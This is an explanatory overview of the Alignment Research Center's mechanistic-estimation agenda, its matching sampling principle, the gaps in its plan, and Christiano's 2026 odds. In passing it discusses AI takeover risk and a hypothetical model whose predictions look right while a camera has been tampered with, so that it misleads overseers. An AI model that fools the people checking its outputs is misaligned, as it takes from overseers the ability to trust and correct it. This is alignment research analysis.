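In a review of ARC's work in 2025, Eric Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of the faster progress to the more specific goal of doing better than random sampling at estimating what networks do. Before that, ARC had wanted mechanistic estimates of mathematical quantities but had no particular standard for when a method was good enough. The matching sampling principle let it compare each method with sampling, by experiment or by proof.

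The new goal also made the research easier to report. Neyman hoped to publish that year's results within months. ARC has since described its general methods for averages of random products, and Wu and colleagues published the work on random networks in 2026.

One outside reader congratulated ARC on genuine progress "after the proverbial 40 years of desert wandering". ARC had long been known for unusually theoretical and abstract work, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account by someone who spent two weeks there at Winer's invitation. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, describes ARC's "current goalpost" as producing estimates at least as accurate as sampling. According to the entry, success should lead to alignment methods that people can read, but ARC does not promise this, since it expects its explanations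 to be incomprehensible to people. The entry's critiques section is empty and it lists Matolcsi's series among the project's outputs, so it is not much of an independent assessment.

### Winer's account of what is missing

Winer agrees that the matching sampling principle made ARC's work more productive. It gave ARC concrete technical problems, and progress on those clarified the larger plan, which led to more technical progress. But his overview also covers the parts of the plan where there has been little such progress. He stresses that he speaks for himself, not for ARC.

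| What the plan needs | Where it stands, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | ARC has a strong method for random multilayer perceptrons and still learns important lessons from each new kind of network |
| Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into advice | ARC has many half-baked ideas and does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem |
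| A way to handle real-world data | ARC has spent very little time on this, but now sees it as a series of bounded technical questions |
| A standard of good behaviour to train towards | ARC has recently spent very little time on this, and Winer considers it the most neglected part |
| Detection of outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | ARC has no well-defined conjecture and has mostly put this on hold |

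The second row matters most for whether explanations can be found, because ARC has to identify structure and use it before it can explain a trained network. Winer would regard continued failure to find good toy examples as a huge red flag, but he doesn't say how long ARC should keep trying.

The same row suggests that ARC had not yet completely solved the problem Neyman described in 2025, which involves a network with one trained layer. If it had, that problem would presumably have counted as a non-trivial structure problem that ARC understood.

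The gap in the fourth row would remain even if explanations were easy to find. ARC would need a mathematical function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. Winer favours an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn, and that defers to their future judgement on hard questions. For such an AI, the function would have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that only persuade the user it has improved. He expects it will be years before ARC can test methods for this.

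Anomaly detection has also lost importance. Checking individual instances was one of the three major challenges in Christiano's original plan, but Winer lists it as optional. ARC now hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate, which would not require judging every output separately.

### Progress, or an easier question?

ARC's new target could be a more precise version of its original question or a retreat to an easier one. The full matching sampling principle is no easier than the original question, because it still implies that all structure affecting a network's averages has a short explanation. If ARC also established the train-and-explain version, it would have most of what it originally hoped for.

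Matching an average would not achieve everything ARC originally planned, because it is less demanding than explaining each case. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 times that a diamond will appear on camera, and is right every time. In 999 cases the diamond is safe, and in one a thief has tampered with the camera. An estimator could correctly deduce the model's perfect record without identifying the tampered case, but the original plan was supposed to identify it.

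The results so far are also much narrower than the principle. ARC has made most of its progress on random networks. An estimator that works on those without advice is no evidence that advice exists for a trained network, or that anyone can find it. ARC hopes to connect the two cases through compression. Until that works for at least one non-trivial example, the connection between the solved problems and the original question remains a conjecture.

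Still, the new target has made it easier to see when ARC is wrong. The success of sampling in Phase 1 of ARC's public contest was a clear setback, and a contest under the old goal probably couldn't have produced one. Christiano once listed a precise goal as a consolation prize, and ARC now partly has one, although "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

The change is progress in defining success, but it has brought much less progress on whether explanations of trained networks can be found. Most of the successful work has been on the easier problems. When Christiano returned to Matolcsi's objections in 2026, he called ARC's new answers "much bolder: less ambiguous, more falsifiable", and thought this was good news because ARC would either succeed or fail sooner. He also said the changes moved the difficulty to the earlier steps of the agenda, by which he meant explaining purely computational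 systems. ARC has so far done this only for the smallest trained networks.

### The odds in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He set three conditions for success. ARC must be able to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods must also work for models trained on real-world data. And the explanations must support accurate estimates, even for questions that sampling cannot answer.

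Christiano's estimate is at the low end of the range that Matolcsi attributed to ARC's staff in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the plan had changed in the meantime. Christiano's estimate also includes a deadline and depends on more than whether explanations can be found efficiently. If the chance of that were 40%, for example, everything else, including meeting the deadline, would need a combined chance of about 25% to give 10% overall.

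Christiano thinks ARC's approach is worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers it the most promising single backup. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Since this is a relative reduction of only 2%, he could support the work even if he expected it to fail.

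Some readers of *Returning to ARC* were more doubtful. One called ARC's approach a bet on P = NP and was confident that it would fail. Someone replied that it might well fail, but that it wasn't a bet on P = NP. ARC hopes to explain networks produced by training, which doesn't require a fast method for every hard search problem. Another reader doubted that alignment can be recovered from a model's computation, since the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what people want and the circumstances. A third asked what would ensure that ARC's methods preserve the intended meaning of a property such as safety. Christiano replied that ARC is currently working on computational questions with precise meanings. He acknowledged that his ideas for later referring to hidden facts about the world, such as whether a diamond is really there, were "far from a complete story".

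He also wrote that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which means between early and mid-2027.
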